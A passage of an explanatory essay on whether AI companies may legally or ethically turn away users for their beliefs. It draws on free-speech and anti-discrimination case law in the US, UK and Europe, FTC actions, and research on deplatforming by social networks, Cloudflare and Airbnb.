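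In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law that makes websites with a large share of sexual material verify that visitors are adults. In 2004 it had held that a comparable federal law probably burdened adults too much. This time it applied a less demanding test, intermediate scrutiny, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). Intermediate scrutiny asks whether a law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Court wrote that the Texas law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*).

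FIRE's *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* criticises the Court for treating sexual material as only "partially protected" and suggests that the justices worked backwards from the result they wanted. An adult who must photograph a driving licence to read something lawful bears a real burden, much like the addressee in *Lamont*. But *Lamont* involved political pamphlets, which no state may keep from adults, whereas states may keep sexual material from children.

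The ruling would probably support a law requiring age checks for chatbots that offer sexual role-play. It gives less support to a law requiring identification for all chatbots, because most of what they produce is also legal for children.

Social media cases are the closest guide to a general requirement, and their results are mixed. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social networks while a challenge continued. Justice Kavanaugh agreed but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025) reports that Bluesky and Nextdoor responded by announcing that they would block every internet address in the state, so adults lost access too. In March 2026 a federal appeals court declined to block a California age-estimation rule as a whole, although it kept other parts of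 the same law on hold, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). The challengers had not met the high standard for striking down a rule before anyone applies it, so particular companies may still be able to challenge it later.

### Official pressure on companies

A government that cannot ban a group's members from using AI might try to get companies to do it. After a mass shooting at a Florida school in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the gun-rights group the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she also privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and argue that companies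 should avoid it, but they may not use threats or favours to get companies to punish it for its views.

The rule would also apply to AI. If a regulator hinted that an AI company would be more likely to get a licence if it had no gun clubs as customers, the clubs would have a claim against the regulator, but not against a company that dropped them by its own choice.

It is hard to prove that government pressure caused a company's decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court rejected a suit by people who blamed federal officials for the removal of their social media posts, because they could not sufficiently connect the officials' contacts with the platforms to the harm they claimed. The platforms had their own reasons for many of the removals, and AI companies would usually have their own reasons for restricting access.

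Judges who read much the same evidence disagreed about why the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites *Vullo* in rejecting the government's argument that a contract dispute involves no protected speech. The judge pointed out that a Pentagon memo blamed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic had kept the same restrictions on military use for two years without officials calling it a danger, and the punishment came the day after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly explained its refusal to drop the last two restrictions. The government therefore had to show that it would have acted even if Anthropic had stayed silent, and the judge found that it had not shown this.

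Two of the three appeals judges in Washington instead concluded from the timeline that the "nub of this dispute was contractual", as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025, and talks continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. Officials acted only when the company refused a term allowing "all lawful uses". The third judge would have ruled for Anthropic because she thought no statute authorised the action, so she did not decide the speech question. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant one.

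The majority's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's opinions alone did not provoke the Pentagon. It is weaker evidence about why the response was so severe, since an official who only wanted a different contract could have bought from another company. The best test would be to compare Anthropic with a supplier that quietly refused the same term. If the Pentagon had labelled that supplier a risk too, the case that it was reacting to Anthropic's conduct rather than its opinions would be much stronger. A similar comparison, with users who behaved the same way but had different politics, would help a user who suspects that an AI company closed their account over their politics.

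### Belief and action in human rights law

Human rights treaties distinguish belief from action more explicitly than the First Amendment does. The most important are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), which most countries have joined, and the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR).

| Article | What a state may never limit | What a state may limit under conditions |
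|---|---|---|
| ICCPR 18 | Having or adopting a religion or belief | Acting on it in worship, practice or teaching |
| ICCPR 19 | Holding an opinion | Expressing it, and seeking or receiving information |
| ECHR 9 | Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Acting on a religion or belief |
| ECHR 10 | Nothing, on its wording | Holding opinions, and giving or receiving information |

A state may limit anything in the last column only if it acts under a clear law, pursues an aim the treaty accepts, such as public safety, and does no more than necessary. It may never penalise a belief itself. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, has also concluded that nobody may force people to reveal their thoughts or religion. A state that made AI users declare their politics when they signed up would therefore violate the treaty even if it never turned anyone away.

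The European Court of Human Rights has decided cases similar to the American ones. In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), it ruled by ten votes to nine that Germany had wrongly dismissed a language teacher for her work in the Communist Party, because nobody had shown that she pushed her views on her pupils. In *Kalda v. Estonia* (2016), it found that a prisoner serving a life sentence should have had access to certain websites with legal information. The prison already let inmates use some official legal sites, so it could not convincingly explain why the others were too dangerous. The ruling is narrower than *Packingham* because it creates no general right to go online, but the court likewise required the state to justify each restriction by what the particular access would allow.

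Human rights law protects hateful expression less than American law does. Article 20 of the ICCPR requires states to prohibit incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence on grounds of nationality, race or religion. Under this system, a state could stop a chatbot from writing racist propaganda for anyone, but it could not stop a racist from using one for unrelated tasks such as planning a holiday. AI companies' policies on extremism already work in a similar way.

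### Should a company follow the doctrine voluntarily?

These treaties also bind states rather than companies. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should respect the same rights, though no court enforces this. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, already uses the three-part test for limiting expression.

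An AI company could draw several lessons from this law. *Elfbrandt* suggests asking what a user has done or intends before restricting them because of a group they belong to. *Packingham* suggests matching the size of a restriction to the danger. A user caught writing malware, for example, would lose help with security work but keep help with a CV. Companies have the technical means to do this, because their vetted-access schemes already set different permissions for different subjects on the same account. *Lamont* is a reason to let people ask about controversial ideas without identifying themselves first.

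The main argument against following First Amendment law as a whole is that it protects too much. The incitement test in *Brandenburg* is based on the assumption that there is usually time to answer a dangerous speech with a better one. But a reply can't undo the damage from a working software exploit, and a model can help a user prepare an attack months before anything is imminent. An AI company that applied the test literally would also have to write recruitment speeches for violent movements as long as nobody was about to act on them. None of the largest American AI companies promises to do that, and few of their customers would want it.

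Scale is another difficulty, because a court may spend a year on one person's rights, with lawyers on both sides and the power to demand evidence, while an AI company makes a huge number of decisions a day and usually has only the conversation to go on. Judges also apply demanding tests to governments because governments can imprison people. A company can't, and users it turns away can often go to a competitor, although this helps less when only two or three companies offer the strongest models. Companies also have expressive rights, and in August 2026 a federal court in San Jose treated a platform's decision to block speech as protected, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026).

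Human rights law avoids the first problem because it allows limits on dangerous expression well before violence is imminent. But words like "necessary" and "public safety" can be read broadly or narrowly, and a company applying them to its own customers would be deciding whether its own restrictions were justified. The rule against penalising belief is the easiest part to adopt because it requires no balancing and leaves every restriction on dangerous requests in place. A company that adopted it would have to keep serving customers whose opinions embarrassed it. Unlike a government, though, the company could withdraw the promise by changing its terms of service.

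## May a private AI company turn away customers for their beliefs?

Private companies are bound by anti-discrimination laws but not by constitutional free speech rights. Whether a business that sells to the public can legally refuse a customer depends on its reason and where the customer lives. Most anti-discrimination laws cover religion but few cover political beliefs, so in much of the United States an AI company could lawfully close someone's account for being a socialist.

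### What American law protects

American laws against refusing service, known as public-accommodations laws, apply regardless of a business's motive for the refusal, according to the legal blog Balkinization (2019). A hotel that turns away Catholics breaks the law whether it does so to please its other guests or because its owner hates Catholics.

Title II of the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers only discrimination based on race, colour, religion and national origin, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can Places of Public Accommodation Exclude People Based on Their Politics?* It also applies only to businesses such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. *Discrimination-Free Zones and Free-to-Discriminate Zones* points out that this leaves most other businesses free to discriminate against customers.

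An AI company is hard to fit into that list. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a Muslim subscriber complained that AOL had tolerated abuse of Muslims in its chat rooms, and a federal court in Virginia held that a chat room was not a "place" under Title II. Courts have split on a similar question in disability law. Some treat a website as a public accommodation in its own right, while others require a link to physical premises, which ChatGPT does not have. An older federal statute, Section 1981, bans racial discrimination in all contracts, but it does not cover religion or politics.

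State and local laws go further. In *Bans on Political Discrimination in Places of Public Accommodation and Housing*, Volokh collected the American laws that protect customers from discrimination over their politics and found that they differ a good deal in what they cover.

| Place | What a business may not hold against a customer | Does it protect a socialist who belongs to no party or group? |
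|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia | Membership of a political party | No |
| Miami Beach | Support for, or involvement in, groups that campaign or lobby | No |
| Lansing, Michigan | Political affiliation or belief | Yes |
| Howard County, Maryland | Opinions about government | Yes |
| Puerto Rico | Political ideas | Yes |
| Seattle | Political ideology, including related conduct that is not seriously disruptive | Yes |

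Laws against discrimination by "creed" do not fill the gaps, because courts have read that word to mean religion.

In 2019 a federal court ruled that the District of Columbia's law applied only to physical places, and so not to online platforms. The D.C. Council amended the law in 2022 to include businesses with no physical location in the District. A registered Republican in Washington would now probably have a claim if an AI company rejected her for her party. It is less clear whether the other local laws cover a company with no local office.

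California matters more, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there. Its Unruh Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by every kind of business. The act lists religion and national origin but not politics, but the state's Supreme Court has treated the list as examples. In 1970 the court wrote that a shopping centre could not exclude members of the John Birch Society, a far-right group, or of the American Civil Liberties Union. In 1982 it wrote that a business may not exclude someone "solely because he falls within a class of persons" whom the owner thinks more likely to misbehave, and it included classes based on political affiliation.

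Neither case was about politics, so the remarks do not bind later courts. Volokh found two federal trial courts that had since said the opposite, though neither discussed the 1982 passage. He also cites a 1988 news report of four people who won a civil rights case after a café ejected them for wearing Nazi pins. If an AI company rejected a Californian for her politics, she would have an arguable case but could lose.

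California's courts have applied the Unruh Act online. In *White v. Square* (2019), a payment service's terms excluded bankruptcy lawyers, and the state Supreme Court held that a lawyer who read them and left without signing up could still sue. By the same logic, someone could challenge an exclusion in an AI company's terms without opening an account. Techdirt's *Advertising* criticises a later appeal ruling, *Liapes v. Facebook*, which allowed claims that Facebook discriminated by age in choosing who saw certain adverts, although age is not on the Act's list either.

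### Britain and Europe

Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids businesses that serve the public to discriminate because of religion or philosophical belief. To decide which beliefs count, courts use a test from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009). Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at a property company, claimed that it had made him redundant because of his belief in a moral duty to act on climate change. The appeal tribunal held that the law could protect a belief like his if it met five conditions:

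1. The person genuinely holds it.
2. It is a belief, and not just an opinion based on the information available at the time.
3. It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
4. It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
5. It is worthy of respect in a democratic society, is compatible with human dignity and does not conflict with other people's fundamental rights.

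The judge thought that socialism or free-market capitalism might qualify for protection, but that supporting a political party would not be enough. British law may therefore protect a committed socialist but not a casual Labour voter. In the District of Columbia, protection depends on party membership, so a socialist who belongs to no party is not protected.

The fifth condition decides most of the hard cases. Maya Forstater, a researcher at a think tank, lost her work there after writing on Twitter that people cannot change their biological sex. An employment tribunal held that her belief was not worthy of respect in a democratic society. In *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021), the appeal tribunal reversed that decision and held that a belief fails this condition only if it is comparable to Nazism or totalitarianism, or supports violence or hatred in the gravest forms. Forstater later won her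 claim. In 2024 the appeal tribunal still refused to protect a form of English nationalism whose holder wanted Muslims expelled.

These were employment cases, but the Act uses the same definition for services. An AI company that closed a British user's account because she shared Forstater's belief would be taking a serious legal risk. Refusing to help her write abusive messages to a transgender colleague would not carry that risk, provided the company refused everyone else too. The company could also turn away a neo-Nazi altogether without breaching this Act.

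European Union law bans racial and sex discrimination in services but covers religion and belief only at work, so protection for customers' beliefs varies by country. In France, refusing someone a service because of their political opinions is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. In Germany, a spa hotel refused to host Udo Voigt, then leader of the far-right NPD, to avoid spoiling other guests' stay. The Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that the hotel could ban him in future for his politics but had to honour the booking it had already confirmed. An AI company in Germany might likewise be free to refuse a new customer for their politics but have to serve an existing subscriber for the rest of a paid year.

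### Refusing a message and refusing a customer

Northern Ireland's own legislation protects political opinion as well as religious belief. In 2014 Gareth Lee, a gay man, ordered a cake from Ashers, a Belfast bakery, with the slogan "Support Gay Marriage". The Christian owners declined to make it and refunded his money. In *Lee v Ashers Baking* (2018), the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the bakery, overturning two lower courts. The owners would have refused the same slogan to a straight customer, so their objection was to the message. Lady Hale added that they could not have refused to serve Lee "because he was a gay man or supported gay marriage".

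The court found the claim about political opinion harder because Lee's opinion and the slogan were almost the same. It still ruled for the owners because it interpreted the legislation in light of their human right not to express a view they deeply disagreed with.

The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). Lorie Smith, a designer in Colorado, wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex marriages. State law would have required her to make those too. The Court held 6–3 that Colorado could not force her to create expression she disagreed with. Both sides had agreed that she would gladly work for gay clients on other projects and that each website would be her own expression. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor argued that Smith's real objection was to the customer, because she would refuse a gay couple even a site identical to one she had sold a straight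 couple.

Suppose a supporter of an imaginary Orchard Party asks a chatbot for a campaign leaflet. If the chatbot refuses to write partisan leaflets for anyone, it applies a content-based restriction and doesn't discriminate against anyone. Volokh describes a case in which officials in Broward County, Florida, reached the same conclusion about a condominium that banned all political events from its clubhouse.

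A different chatbot might write leaflets, but not for Orchard's supporters. A tester can find out whether the company objects to the message or the customer by changing one at a time. A politics teacher who belongs to no party asks for a sample Orchard leaflet, and then an Orchard supporter asks for a leaflet for a rival party. If the teacher gets a leaflet and the supporter doesn't, the company is refusing the customer, and it can hardly claim to object to Orchard's message after writing it for the teacher. If the chatbot writes the rival leaflet for both people but the Orchard leaflet for neither, the company is refusing the message, as Ashers did. That still affects mainly Orchard's supporters, since few other people want the leaflet, so even a lawful rule of this kind would be politically one-sided.

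Finally, a chatbot might refuse Orchard's supporters all help, even with a spreadsheet formula. No message is involved, so the company has no defence under either *Ashers* or *303 Creative*. The refusal would break Seattle's law if that law applies to the company, and it might break the Unruh Act. It would probably be legal in Texas.

The two rulings may also protect AI companies less than they protect bakers. A person had to ice the cake, and Smith would have designed each site herself, but a chatbot writes huge numbers of texts on other people's instructions. If courts decide that those texts are not speech, the company loses the defence from *303 Creative*. If they decide that the texts are the company's own speech, the company keeps that defence but will find it harder to deny responsibility when a text defames somebody.

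### Why a company might want the freedom to refuse

One argument for letting companies choose their customers is freedom of association. In *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000), the US Supreme Court let the Boy Scouts exclude a gay scoutmaster because his presence would have interfered with the views the organisation wanted to express. That reasoning applies better to a campaign group than to a company that sells subscriptions to the public. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, even where a business does have such a claim, courts might uphold bans on political discrimination, as they generally have upheld bans on discrimination by race, sex and religion.

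Editorial discretion is a better argument, at least for limits on what a model writes. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, but the majority explained that choosing and arranging posts for a feed is expressive activity that the First Amendment protects. The majority also wrote that it is not the government's job "to decide what counts as the right balance of private expression" (quoted in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke*, 2026).

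An AI company could argue that training a model to answer in a certain way is a similar choice. But Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, questioned whether anyone with free speech rights makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. The majority also left open whether services such as email, online payments and ride-hailing involve any editing. Help with a spreadsheet is more like those services than like a news feed, so *Moody* gives much stronger support to a company that declines to write propaganda than to one that closes a propagandist's account.

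Companies also worry about their reputation, and Seattle's civil rights office has been sympathetic to that concern. It accepted an insurance agency's decision to fire an employee after customers learned that she belonged to a white nationalist organisation, partly because clients had left and strangers were harassing the agency. Volokh warns that under this reasoning the law would not in practice protect sufficiently unpopular beliefs, because a business could always point to public hostility.

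A Scottish court was stricter in 2022. It ordered a Glasgow arena to pay the American evangelist Franklin Graham's organisation more than £97,000 for discriminating on the ground of religion or belief. The arena had cancelled a booking for an event with Graham after protests about his views. The Scottish approach seems better, since customers with popular opinions seldom need this protection. The reputational argument is also weaker for a chatbot than for an arena, because the public can't see who is using Claude and usually learns of a notorious customer only when that person publishes something the model wrote.

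Safety is a more serious reason. In another Seattle case, a restaurant refused to serve a member of Patriot Prayer, a group linked to political violence, because it feared a fight between him and other diners. The civil rights office allowed this too. Chatbot users never meet, so an AI company would have to show that the person might use the model to cause harm. Volokh notes that all of these laws let a business exclude people for their own past violence, even if it happened elsewhere. A company can therefore ban a user who has planned an attack without needing an exception for ideology.

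### Should AI companies have to serve everyone?

Railways and telephone companies are common carriers, which the law requires to serve everyone on reasonable terms. A telephone company may not cut off a customer for being a communist, and people don't assume that it agrees with what he says on the phone. Justice Thomas suggested in 2021 that states might treat large social media platforms similarly.

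Texas and Florida passed laws that year that drew on this idea. The Texas law, HB 20, forbids platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States to remove users or their posts because of viewpoint, including views the user expressed elsewhere. Florida's SB 7072 fines platforms up to $250,000 a day for banning candidates for office and requires them to apply their moderation standards consistently.

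Lawmakers wrote Texas's HB 20 and Florida's SB 7072 with social media in mind. HB 20 covers services where users communicate with one another, and a chatbot mostly isn't one. Florida's looser definition includes any large "information service" or "access software provider" that gives many users access to a server. Read literally, that could include ChatGPT, though no court has had to decide.

The case for a duty to serve customers regardless of their beliefs is in some ways stronger for AI than for social media. A platform that hosts an extremist shows his posts to other people, while a chatbot's reply normally goes to one person in private, like a phone call. People also use chatbots for ordinary work, so losing access could harm someone far more than losing an audience would. But the case is weaker because a rejected user can often switch to a competitor.

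But a telephone company carries words that its customers write, while an AI model writes the words itself and sometimes acts on the user's behalf. A duty to answer every lawful request would force companies to answer many requests they now refuse for safety reasons. HB 20 makes exceptions for unlawful expression and some threats and incitement, but an explanation of how to exploit a software flaw is often lawful.

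A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The company would have to open an account for anyone who follows its rules of conduct, but it could still decline any particular message. This is roughly the line the court drew in *Ashers*, and it resembles the public-accommodations laws that already protect political belief. Volokh believes those laws are generally constitutional but takes no position on whether they are wise. Under this duty, however, a company that suspended a dangerous user would sometimes have to prove in court that politics was not the reason.

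### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has tried to use consumer protection law for a similar purpose. In February 2025 its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opened an inquiry into how technology platforms deny or degrade users' access because of their speech or affiliations. The FTC's (2025) request for comments also covered activities outside the platform, so it would include closing an account over the holder's party membership. Kelley Drye's *FTC Takes Step to End “Tyranny of Big Tech” with RFI* notes that the agency defined platforms to include many kinds of internet services.

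More than 3,000 comments arrived. In August, Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026) reported that the FTC was in the final stages of preparing a possible lawsuit against YouTube over suspended accounts and removed or demoted content. It relied on unnamed people familiar with the investigation, some of whom also described disagreement among the agency's career staff. The FTC had not announced a lawsuit by the start of December.

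The agency's theory is that YouTube may have deceived people into signing up by publishing one set of rules and enforcing another. "Whatever your policies are, you have to follow them," Ferguson said that month. FIRE replies that he is calling editorial decisions he dislikes false advertising. Reason doubts that an unwelcome moderation decision is the kind of consumer injury the law was meant to address, especially since YouTube is free. An AI company that charges a monthly fee could not rely on the point about free service.

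Even if courts accept the theory, it requires companies to be honest, not to treat customers equally. A company that openly refused to serve Orchard's supporters would not be deceiving anyone. A company that reserves the right to suspend any user for any reason, as SpaceXSI does, has also made few promises it could break. OpenAI may have taken on more risk by promising objective criteria for access to its security models.

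Ferguson has a broader theory that could apply to an openly announced ban. In letters to four payment companies in March 2026, he argued that cutting off a customer can be unfair as well as deceptive. According to State AG Report's *FTC Warns Major Payment Companies on “Debanking”*, he thought this particularly likely when the customer's speech has no logical connection to the commercial relationship. A user's opinion on abortion, for example, has no logical connection to their need for help with a spreadsheet. But Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Warning Letters Signal Continued Federal Focus on Debanking and Financial Access* (2026) describes using the unfairness rule against viewpoint-based closures as "contested legal terrain".

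### Proposals aimed at AI

Officials concerned with AI have mostly worried about what models output, not who can use them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". The same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some of their chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on fighting antisemitism.

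On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) traces the proposal to an earlier presidential order about state AI laws. The FTC (2026) says a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorts a model's outputs to serve "undisclosed ideological objectives". The agency argues that this holds even when the company is trying to comply with a state law, and it singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. It accepted comments until 31 July and had not issued a final version by early December.

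In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. An agency that decides which answers are ideologically distorted can indeed favour its own side's opinions. The FTC's draft would be easier to defend if it were applied to a company that secretly gave some customers worse answers because of their politics. An investigator could then compare the answers different users received to the same question, without deciding which political view was correct.

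## What do bans by social media platforms and banks show?

Social networks, internet companies and banks were removing customers for their affiliations, or for things they did elsewhere, years before people had chatbot accounts. Researchers have measured the effects of some of those bans, and journalists have found cases in which companies banned people by mistake. Some of this evidence applies to AI much better than the rest, because deplatforming (removing a person or group from an online service altogether) usually takes away an audience, while a chatbot ban takes away a private tool.

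### Judging customers by what they do elsewhere

In November 2017 Twitter announced that users could not "affiliate with organizations" that use or promote violence against civilians, on or off Twitter. Fortune (2017) pointed out that the rule covered people who never promoted violence on Twitter, and asked how staff would tell a group's official position from its members' behaviour. Twitter began enforcing the rule on 18 December. *Twitter suspends white nationalists as it enforces new rules* (Olson, 2017) reports that one of the first accounts suspended belonged to Britain First, a small far-right group that posted inflammatory videos about Muslims.

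The site is now called X, and its *Violent and hateful entities policy* (2023) still bars affiliation, although the examples it gives are things people do for a group, such as recruiting or spreading propaganda. X suspends offenders immediately and permanently, so they can appeal only afterwards. It may exempt governments, as well as groups that have reformed or joined a peace process.

Meta's *Dangerous organisations and individuals* policy comes closer to judging belief. Meta lists violent and hateful organisations based on their behaviour online and offline, and removes anyone who claims to belong to one. A user who writes "I am a grand dragon of the KKK" breaks the rule without threatening anybody. Meta also removes people who "ascribe to" Nazism, white supremacy, white nationalism or white separatism. This is a belief-based restriction, and Meta's rules for its AI products contain no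 similar one.

Meta relies mostly on users' posts as evidence. Users may report on a listed group, discuss it neutrally or condemn it, but Meta removes a post if the user's intention is unclear. Users can appeal, and the Oversight Board may take up the case. They have more trouble finding out in advance which groups are on the list. Outsiders learned most of the names only in 2021, when The Intercept published a leaked copy.

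The streaming site Twitch adopted a more careful procedure. Twitch's *Our Plan for Addressing Severe Off-Service Misconduct* (2021) lists offences for which users can lose their accounts, even if the offence happened entirely off the site. Most are acts, such as terrorist recruiting or sexual assault, but the list also includes "leadership or membership in a known hate group". Twitch hired an outside law firm to help investigate and promised to act only on a preponderance of evidence, meaning that the accusation is more likely true than false. The evidence can include screenshots, interviews and police filings, once investigators have verified them. Twitch takes no action against the account until the investigation ends.

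Twitch doesn't always tell people that it is investigating their behaviour off its site, and it keeps the results private, so outsiders can't check whether it treats similar cases alike. Under Twitch's *Community Guidelines*, anyone who thinks a penalty was a mistake can appeal. Twitch also admitted that these investigations are slow and "vastly more complex" than those into behaviour on its site, where it holds the records. An AI company that wanted to judge its users' lives outside the chat would face the same difficulty with far more users.

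### Cloudflare's change of mind

Cloudflare protects websites against attacks that flood them with traffic until they go offline. In August 2017 it dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, had tolerated the site's views for years. Prince explains in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the tipping point came when the people behind the site claimed that Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology. Cloudflare gave them no appeal and took steps to stop them ever signing up again.

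Prince immediately criticised his own decision, calling it "arbitrary" in an internal email quoted by Fortune (2017). He thought due process required public rules that people could know in advance, and he had acted without any. EFF warned that companies would soon use the same tactic against people with more sympathetic opinions.

Cloudflare dropped another site, the conspiracy forum 8chan, in 2019. After both bans, authoritarian governments tried much more often to get it to stop protecting human rights organisations. Prince and Starzak write in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* that these governments often quoted the company's own justification back to it. In 2022 Cloudflare concluded that it should not have the power to drop sites from its security services over their content, and compared itself to a telephone company. It still enforces sanctions and removes illegal material.

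Cloudflare made an exception to its new position within days. In September 2022 it blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users stalked and harassed people, many of them transgender. Fortune's *Anti-trans stalkers on harassment site Kiwi Farms got so bad* (2022) quotes Cloudflare as citing an "immediate threat to human life". This was a better reason than the one for dropping the Daily Stormer, because it concerned what people were about to do. Such exceptions have stayed rare. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* lists no voluntary terminations between July 2024 and June 2025.

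### How Airbnb's ban spread

In 2017 Airbnb users alerted the company to a Daily Stormer discussion in which people planned where to stay for a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Quartz reports that the company investigated case by case, then cancelled bookings and closed accounts. All Airbnb users had promised to accept people regardless of race or religion, and the company argued that these guests would break that promise. *Airbnb Blocked People Who Were Using It to Attend a Far-Right Rally* (Gajanan, 2017) reports that the rally's organiser, Jason Kessler, asked whether Airbnb would do the same to Black Lives Matter activists.

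The evidence in 2017 connected particular bookings to a particular event, but later evidence was looser. In 2019 someone leaked the email addresses of members of Iron March, a neo-Nazi forum. Airbnb compared them with its own records and took action on more than 60 accounts, according to its *An update on our work to uphold our Community Standards*. An address on such a list is good evidence that its owner joined the forum, but the owner might be a journalist or researcher who was watching the members. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Airbnb removed over 130 more people, relying partly on news reports and the police for their names.

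By 2023 Airbnb was also banning people because of who they knew. That year it removed the parents of Lauren Southern, a far-right Canadian activist. It soon reversed the decision and called it a mistake. According to Fox News, Southern replied that her parents had never appealed. She had complained publicly, and a television producer had asked the company about the case.

Vice's *Airbnb Is Banning People Who Are ‘Closely Associated’ With Already-Banned Users* describes a woman named Amanda who booked a house with her boyfriend's credit card. He had a conviction for a white-collar offence, and Airbnb banned her as "closely associated" with him. She appealed and lost within two days. After Vice asked about her, Airbnb invited the boyfriend to appeal and said Amanda could return only if he won.

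Airbnb has a reasonable argument for some of these bans. If it bans a guest for a serious incident, and a new account then books the same house for the same dates with the same card, the guest is probably evading the ban. But a shared card is much better evidence that one person has two accounts than that two people share the same intentions.

Airbnb still tells members of terrorist, organised criminal and violent racist groups that they are not welcome. But Jess Hernandez, who investigated extremists for the company until November 2023, alleges that managers told her team to reinstate users it had removed over the Capitol attack. Duffy reports in *Airbnb undermined team that removed extremist users, whistleblower claims* that Airbnb denies scaling the work back.

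### What changed on the platforms

Bans have usually reduced hateful or misleading material on the service that imposed them. In 2015 Reddit closed several forums, including one devoted to mocking fat people and another to racism against Black people. In *You Can’t Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues analysed more than 100 million posts and comments to see what those two forums' members did next. They listed hateful words typical of the two forums and compared the members with similar users elsewhere on the site. More members than expected left Reddit. Those who stayed used at least 80 percent less hate speech, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

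When Reddit closed forums, most of their members kept their accounts, but other research has examined bans on individual people. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021) used more than 49 million tweets to study bans on three right-wing figures, Alex Jones, Milo Yiannopoulos and Owen Benjamin. Afterwards, Twitter users talked about all three much less, and the men's supporters posted fewer and less toxic tweets.

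Three famous men are a small sample, and Twitter users might have discussed them elsewhere. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) addresses both problems by covering 165 bans on 101 influencers and measuring attention outside the platforms that banned them. A year after a ban, Google searches for the person were an estimated 63 percent lower than they would have been without it, and visits to their Wikipedia page were 43 percent lower. Temporary bans also reduced attention.

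The research closest to an affiliation-based restriction comes from Facebook. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied six occasions when the company removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. It followed 26,359 people who had seen or responded to those members' posts. Because the removals happened at different times, it could compare audiences that had just lost their leaders with audiences that still had them. People had been seeing an average of 4.9 hateful items a day, and after the removals they saw nearly half an item less. The fall remained after excluding the removed members' posts, so people did not make up the difference with hate from elsewhere on Facebook.

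The drop of a tenth in hateful material is modest. The people who had followed the organisations most closely viewed and wrote more hateful posts at first, though this reversed within two months. Thomas and Wahedi worked for Meta, which had an interest in showing that its removals worked, and they could not see what people read on other sites. Their design is still stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, because the timing of the removals depended on when investigators finished their work.

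Twitter carried out a larger purge after the Capitol attack, removing about 70,000 accounts. McCabe and colleagues (2024) tracked more than 500,000 users and found that misinformation fell, even among those who had followed the removed accounts but were not removed themselves, according to Tech Policy Press. But the attack and the change of president happened in the same few weeks, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the bans caused.

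### Where banned people went

A ban can make one service more pleasant while moving the problem to another. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) studied two Reddit communities that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. The_Donald was for supporters of Donald Trump, and Incels was for men who blamed women and their own looks for not having a partner. The researchers collected more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. To estimate how daily activity changed, they fitted one straight line to the data before the move and another to the data after it, leaving out the 15 chaotic days on each side, and measured the jump between the lines.

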